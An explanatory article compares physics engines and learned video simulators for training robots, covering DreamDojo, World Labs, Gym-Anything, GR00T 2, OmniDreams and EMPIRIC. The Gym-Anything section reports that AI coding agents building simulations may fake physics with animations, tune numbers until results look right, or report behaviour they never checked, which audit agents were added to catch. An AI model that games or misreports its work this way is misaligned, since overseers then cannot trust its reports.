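In the interview with Patel, Levine said that experience a system generates for itself lets it rehearse and compare alternatives, but "somehow information about the world needs to get injected into the system". People who write a physics engine put in what they know about mechanics. Levine thought that a very good learned model was probably a more powerful source of synthetic experience, because it may capture fine details that nobody could write down. But it has to learn those details from real experience first.

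That is partly an argument for DreamDojo. The network has trained on 44,711 hours of real video, so a policy taught from a few hundred demonstrations could learn something new from it, such as how a towel hangs when a hand lifts one corner. But if a particular kind of slip is missing from all the recordings, a million rollouts are unlikely to teach the policy how it really happens.

One reader of the essay replied that training on the real thing is obviously best, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. The reader pointed out that tennis players can develop most of their skill in drills before they face strong opponents. Recent Nvidia results support this view. Humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* reports that the EgoScale project pretrained a policy on 20,000 hours of human video, then added 50 hours of recordings from gloves and only four hours of teleoperation.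 The robot could then sort cards and handle syringes. Docca reports that GR00T 2, which Nvidia introduced in November 2026, averaged 71 percent success on 50 tasks with one demonstration per task and 95 percent with five.

The two results suggest that a new task may need very little additional robot data once a policy has learned enough from other sources. Neither shows that robots can do without real data, because human video is real data and GR00T 2's training also included robot recordings.

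The best reply to Levine is that a robot needs to know what to do as well as how the world works. A physics engine's equations of motion fit on a page and describe most of what matters when a humanoid falls over, but the humanoid still needed ten simulated years of practice to learn to walk. That practice added no information about gravity, but it produced a policy that could stay upright. Jia and colleagues' arm likewise learned to grasp a real block without any real-world attempts.

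Levine's argument is stronger when success depends on a fact that the simulator has wrong. If every simulated mango is dry, more practice will only make a policy better at a grip that lets a wet mango slip. In a more recent conversation on the podcast Automated, Levine still emphasises the right real-world data and improvement through use. For a learned simulator, that data would have to include wet mangoes.

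On Fan's four limits, the three options compare as follows.

| Limit | Real robot | Physics engine | DreamDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One second per second, plus resets | About 1,000 seconds per second with images on one card, and 10,000 without | About one second per second on one H100 |
| Wear | Every attempt causes some | None in rollouts; some tasks need no robot recordings | None in rollouts; post-training and checks need the robot |
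| Safety | Attempts can do harm | Attempts are harmless, but missing physics can hide a danger | Attempts are harmless, but the video shows too few failures and no forces |
| Resets | Usually by hand, and never exact | Exact, including weight and friction | From any suitable image, but without control over what the camera can't see |

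## Is hand-building simulated worlds still the obstacle, and can the two methods be combined?

A physics engine is faster than DreamDojo and easier to control, but someone has to build the scene first. For a new kitchen, DreamDojo needs only a photograph. Skipping the modelling, as Fan proposed, helps a great deal if each kitchen takes weeks to model, but only a little if software can do it overnight.

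DreamDojo also requires manual work, but for each kind of robot rather than each scene. Suppose a person needs 40 hours to model a kitchen. A company that wants to test one robot in 100 kitchens would spend 4,000 hours modeling them for a physics engine, but only a few days taking photographs for DreamDojo. To test ten kinds of robot in one kitchen with a physics engine, it would spend 40 hours on the scene and could often get models of the robots from their manufacturers. With DreamDojo, it would need ten sets of recordings and ten rounds of post-training. Software that cut the modeling time for each kitchen from 40 hours to two would remove most of DreamDojo's advantage in the 100-kitchen test.

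Demand for scenes is likely to grow. Vedder notes that developers of language models now spend most of their training compute in reinforcement learning environments. If robotics goes the same way, as he and Fan both expect, people won't be able to build enough scenes by hand.

### Copying a real task

In July 2026, World Labs presented a system from SceniX, the robot-simulation company it had just acquired. Engineers record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, and the system builds a simulation from these recordings. They check the simulation by sending the same commands to the real and simulated robots and comparing the images, the objects' movements and the outcomes. A mismatch, such as a box that tips over only in the real world, means the simulation is wrong somewhere.

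The engineers can then vary the lighting, clutter, camera position and physics to turn one task into thousands of versions. They train a policy on these versions, look for conditions in which it fails, and generate more versions with those conditions for further training.

World Labs' technology combines 3D environments from generative models with robot simulation, with the modelling technique chosen to suit the task. It provides exact object positions, contacts and forces during training, so in that respect it is closer to a physics engine than to DreamDojo. The technology is proprietary, and World Labs doesn't specify which parts are learned.

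World Labs reports that policies trained without any real-world data ran for an hour without intervention on each of five tasks. One robot routed a power cord around a refrigerator, another plugged and unplugged cables, and a third moved test tubes. The other two tasks were picking single markers and single pencils out of a pile. The cord and cable tasks are impressive choices because cables are hard for physics engines to simulate.

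The company doesn't say how many attempts each hour included. If moving a test tube took 30 seconds, an hour would include 120 attempts, and 120 successes in a row would show with 95 percent confidence that the policy fails less than 2.5 percent of the time. That would be far better than most results for robot hands and arms. Slower tasks would give weaker evidence because fewer attempts fit in an hour.

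World Labs also tested policies that pass a cube from one robot arm to the other. It ran each checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times on the robot, half of them with the cube in positions outside the range used in training. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the robot, and succeeded and failed in similar regions. The simulation also reproduced a case in which the robot grasped the cube close to its edge and barely completed the task.

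World Labs doesn't report how long a reconstruction takes or how much of the work people do. Someone has to record the task and demonstrate it first, so "zero real-world training data" is true of the policy but not of the whole process.

### Coding agents that write the physics

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, treat building a simulation as a programming job and give it to AI agents. To decide what to build, they used a language model to break down the tasks of US occupations into small physical actions, which they weighted by economic value. The actions are grouped by type, and one group, "tighten", contains 529 of them, from driving screws to threading spark plugs. They selected 120 groups and have built simulations for 25. They call the collection RoboWorld, but it is unrelated to the learned simulator of the same name that Jeon and colleagues used to rank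 policies.

For each simulation, a creation agent studies how people do the work, writes the code and collects evidence that the result behaves correctly. Four audit agents then read the code, repeat the measurements and report faults for the creation agent to fix. One of the four tries to break the simulation using only commands that a robot could give. The cycle runs three times. Every agent is a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

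Earlier AI systems of this kind arranged objects inside an existing engine, but these agents also write physics that engines lack. In the wine-pouring simulation, 93,750 particles make up the wine in a full bottle. Trapped air makes the bottle glug, and it empties at the rate researchers measured for a real one. In a chemistry simulation, each particle of liquid carries its own mixture of chemicals, so pink appears where a drop lands and fades as the robot swirls the flask.

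The audits were necessary because, Aggarwal and Welleck found, an agent may otherwise replace missing physics with an animation, adjust numbers until the result looks right or report behaviour it never checked. In the welding simulation, the physics engine moved a loose bracket but the heat calculation kept a copy in the old place, so the torch welded a bracket that was no longer there. In another simulation, sauce leaked through the steel wall of a pan. The agent assigned to break the simulations found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In one, pushing a football into the turf launched it at high speed, which is the kind of error that reinforcement learning would exploit.

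Claude Opus 5.5 also compared each finished simulation with the best earlier one for the same kind of action, without labels showing which was which. It rated the new one's physics better in 76 percent of comparisons and its appearance better in 80 percent. This is weak evidence, because the same model built and judged the simulations and may make the same mistakes about how wine pours in both tasks. Measurements such as the bottle's emptying rate are more convincing.

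The simulations can already produce training data. A Claude model with access to the exact simulated state wrote programs that control two robot arms in a pair of gift-box tasks, and the programs succeeded from 96.7 percent of 2,048 starting situations. Aggarwal and Welleck trained the policy π0.5 on 1,000 of the successful runs, using only camera images and the robot's own joint readings. Its success rate in simulation rose from 0 to 53 percent. Aggarwal and Welleck write only that such a policy can "in principle" run on a real robot.

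Three leading AI models, each controlling the simulated robots directly, failed all 25 of the collection's test tasks. The auditors had checked that every step of a task was physically possible, sometimes by applying an artificial force, such as one that pulls the cap off a marker. But a task can be impossible as a whole even if each step is possible, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures were caused by the simulation until something completes these tasks from start to finish.

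### What still takes a person

Aggarwal and Welleck themselves wrote the standards that the agents work to: ten criteria for a good simulation, six for a good task, and checklists for the agents that audit tasks. These audits often caught scoring mistakes. In a barcode-scanning task, for instance, an untouched shelf scored higher than one that the robot had partly scanned.

The agents take masses, friction values and liquid properties from datasheets and published tables where these exist. Nobody publishes the friction of a particular worn chopping board, so someone has to measure it or record a robot pushing something across the board, as World Labs does when it compares a copy with the original.

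Nvidia is automating other parts of the work. According to Docca, its Video to Data software turns videos of people into simulated robot demonstrations, and its GRAIL project generates simulator-ready 3D objects and scenes. GRAIL's full title describes its output as coming "from World Models", so a learned model helps to create the content for a physics engine. GRAIL was one of six finalists for the best paper award at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in November 2026. Docca gives no success rates for either project.

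Fan himself has worked on this problem. He is a co-author of SimFoundry, a system for automated scene generation cited in *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026). SimFoundry's stated purpose, like DreamDojo's, is to train and evaluate policies.

Hand-building is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, and more of the remaining work is checking that the simulation is accurate. This narrows DreamDojo's advantage, because its users also have to check its predictions against a real robot. When it makes an error, such as showing sauce leaking through a pan, they can't find the cause by reading the code.

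### What Nvidia does in practice

Nvidia's announcements at CoRL involved both kinds of simulation. Isaac Lab 3.0, its robot-training simulator, lets researchers switch between two physics engines, the older PhysX and the newer, open-source Newton. With Newton, it can simulate cables, cloth and hands with many joints, and Docca's examples include a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip. AI agents can set up the training scenes. These additions, which came nine months after DreamDojo, address several of the weaknesses of engine-based simulation that made learned simulators attractive.

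GR00T 2, the robot policy that Nvidia introduced at the same conference, builds on Cosmos, the family of video models from which DreamDojo also comes. DreamDojo receives an action and predicts the next images. GR00T 2 predicts the images and the action together, which can be written as

p(s′, a | s, instruction)

where s is what the robot senses now, a is its action and s′ is what it will see next. When the robot is about to push a part into a slot, for example, the network predicts both the arm's movement and what the part will do on contact. Video of people can therefore help to train it even without robot commands.

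易 (2026) describes the training data in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Nvidia used about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, nine times as much as for DreamDojo, along with 10,000 hours of demonstrations with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. Collecting that much teleoperation with one robot, at three hours a day, would take more than 21 years. As Nvidia increased the amount of human video, a measure of progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent.

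In Nvidia's test on 50 new tasks, GR00T 2 succeeded in 40 percent of attempts without any demonstrations and in 95 percent after five demonstrations per task. The five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training takes about half an hour on one consumer graphics card. A developer may not need either kind of simulator to get started on a task that a robot can learn this quickly.

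Simulation is more useful afterwards, for making a policy reliable. A robot that succeeds 95 percent of the time still fails once in 20 attempts, which is too often for most factories. Vedder argues that people can't keep correcting a policy by hand until it is reliable enough at each new task, and that reinforcement learning has to take over.

MicroAGI, an Nvidia partner, already works this way. It uses reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm. MicroAGI's software automatically builds and calibrates the simulated scenes. So a policy that learned from video is now training in a physics engine, even though Nvidia has its own learned simulator. Docca doesn't report how often the robot succeeds.

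Fan said nothing about simulation in his CoRL keynote, according to 易's account. He opened with "winter is coming", a joke about general-purpose AI models that can now control robots. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, had completed 74.8 percent of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated test, but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action. He closed by announcing that summer had arrived with GR00T 2.

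Fan's most recent known statement on simulation is from a talk in July. The organiser's summary, RAISE Summit's *Robotics* (2026), repeats his formula from April, "compute now equals environment equals data". In April, his environments included both scanned scenes in ordinary simulation and DreamDojo. Nvidia is evidently using both methods, and nothing it announced in November suggests that it plans to give up physics engines.

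### An engine for the traffic and a network for the picture

The two kinds of simulator can also work together in a single rollout. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes such a system for self-driving cars. A conventional program, AlpaSim, tracks the road and the vehicles, and a network adapted from Cosmos-Predict2.5 generates the car's camera views.

1. The driving policy looks at the latest images and chooses an action.
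2. AlpaSim updates the car's position.
3. The software draws a simple diagram from the camera's new viewpoint, with lines for lanes and crosswalks and boxes for other road users.
4. OmniDreams turns the diagram into realistic video, guided by its previous frames and a text description of the weather and light.
5. The policy receives the new images, and the cycle repeats.

The single-camera version generates eight frames per cycle. It produces 68 frames per second on one Nvidia GB300 chip, and each frame has nearly three times as many pixels as DreamDojo's. If the video plays at 30 frames per second, like the training recordings, the model generates it more than twice as fast as real time.

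This division solves several of DreamDojo's problems. A truck that disappears behind a building stays in AlpaSim's records, so it can come out on the other side. A program can check for collisions from the vehicles' positions, without anyone judging the video. Nobody has to model snow or a mattress tied to a car's roof, because the network learned what such things look like.

It also has limits. A request for snow changes how the scene looks, but the simulated car will skid only if AlpaSim's own calculation includes the loss of grip. The other road users follow paths obtained in advance, for example from a recorded drive. If the policy brakes where the original driver didn't, the car behind may keep following its recorded path and hit the policy's car, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

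The diagrams need far more labelling than DreamDojo's videos. Nvidia trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of driving. The lane lines and signs came from existing city maps, and software marked every vehicle and pedestrian in three dimensions.

Driving suits this arrangement because a car is supposed to avoid touching anything except the road. A robot hand's hardest problems occur when it touches things. The engine would still have to calculate that contact, and a more realistic image of a mango wouldn't correct an error in the friction of its skin.

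### An engine that acquires new rules

Physics engines often leave out mechanisms, such as glue that hardens or wind from a fan. Engineers have long corrected for missing effects with small neural networks trained on real recordings. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang and colleagues instead have an AI agent experiment with an unfamiliar object and write the missing mechanism as a program.

The simulation's state has two parts:

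x = (x_engine, x_new)

The engine stores the positions and velocities of the objects in x_engine. The agent's program stores whatever else matters in x_new. For glue, that might be how long each pair of blocks has been touching. At every step, the engine moves the objects, the program updates the contact times, and any pair that has touched for longer than the curing time becomes joined. The engine alone then computes what happens when a robot lifts one end of the glued beam.

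Two blocks look the same whether or not the glue between them has hardened. DreamDojo's faster version uses only the last 1.2 seconds of video, so it couldn't reliably predict whether the blocks would separate. The agent's program can predict this because it tracks how long the glue has been drying.

The agent doesn't know the curing time at first. It estimates a range of plausible values from its experiments, along with values for friction, mass and other unknowns, and draws K sets of values from these ranges. It then simulates each plan under every set:

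estimated chance of success = (1/K) Σᵢ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is 1 if the plan works under set i and 0 if it doesn't. If a plan works under 45 of 50 sets, its estimated chance is 90 percent.

When the estimate is too low, the agent can look for an experiment that would narrow the ranges. Let rᵢ be the chance of a "yes" result, such as "the blocks stay together", under set i. The expected information is

I = H(r̄) − (1/K) Σᵢ H(rᵢ)

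where r̄ is the average of the rᵢ, and H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain result to 1 for a fair coin toss. If half the sets predict a definite yes and the other half a definite no, the experiment is worth one bit, because its result rules out half of them. If every set predicts a 50 percent chance, the result is just as uncertain but the experiment is worth nothing.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including building a glued bridge and heating jugs of water. The agent received an engine that lacked the relevant mechanism, which it had to discover. It succeeded in all 25 runs, as did an agent that received the correct physics from the start. An agent that had the scene and the engine's code but no method for adding mechanisms succeeded in 14 runs, and one that wrote its own simulator from scratch succeeded in 16.

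Estimating uncertainty helped most when a mistake couldn't be undone. In one task, the agent had to release balloons tied to a box so that the box settled at a certain height. Two versions of the method that lacked full uncertainty estimates failed five of their ten runs, every time because a balloon burst on the ceiling.

One demonstration also used a real robot. After two gusts from a fan, the agent estimated the wind's force and the masses of two dominoes. It worked out that the fan couldn't blow the green domino far enough, so it stood the other domino upwind to knock the green one into place. It predicted a slide of 10.1 cm, give or take 2.3 cm, and the domino slid 9.9 cm.

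This is only one case, and Liang and colleagues supplied the shapes of the objects in advance. The thinking also takes a median of 107 minutes per simulated run. But retraining DreamDojo needs many recordings and many chips, so a robot couldn't learn about a new glue that way from two or three attempts.

### Learning from an engine's video

An engine can also help by producing some of a learned simulator's training video. Conventional simulators supplied some of the video for RynnWorld-Latent, for example. Nvidia trained Cosmos 3, the video model that RynnWorld-Latent is built on, on 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). "Synthetic" could mean rendered by an engine or generated by another video model.

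Such video could supply the failures that DreamDojo's recordings lack. An engine can simulate 10,000 slightly different drops of a cup overnight. But the learned simulator would also pick up the engine's mistakes, such as contacts that are too soft.

### Which tasks suit which simulator

Researchers have rarely, if ever, trained the same policy in both kinds of simulator and then run both versions on one robot, so the evidence comes from separate projects.

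Physics engines are clearly ahead for walking and balance, as the stair-climbing humanoid in *SSR* showed. Learned simulators have improved real robots on short handling tasks. An engine is also the safer choice for handling rigid parts of known shape, especially if force matters.

Learned simulators have worked best for comparing policies across many real places, as Jeon and colleagues did, because nobody has to reconstruct each place first. They also make sense for improving a policy that often fails at a task nobody has modelled, as in the GroundedDream experiment.

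Learned simulators have yet to show an advantage with cloth and cables, although they should have one, since a video model needs no measurements of stiffness. In one of DreamFAR's simulated attempts, a T-shirt folded several seconds sooner than the real one, while World Labs' robots handled real cables for an hour after practising in a simulation with explicit contacts and forces. Learned simulators are more promising for loose soil, which physics engines simulate very slowly, provided that the generated soil moves like real soil.

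Combining the two methods works well when each can handle a separate part of the simulation. In driving, a conventional program can compute positions while a neural network generates the appearance. When a household robot meets an unfamiliar glue or fan, the physics engine already simulates gravity and contact and lacks only the new mechanism.
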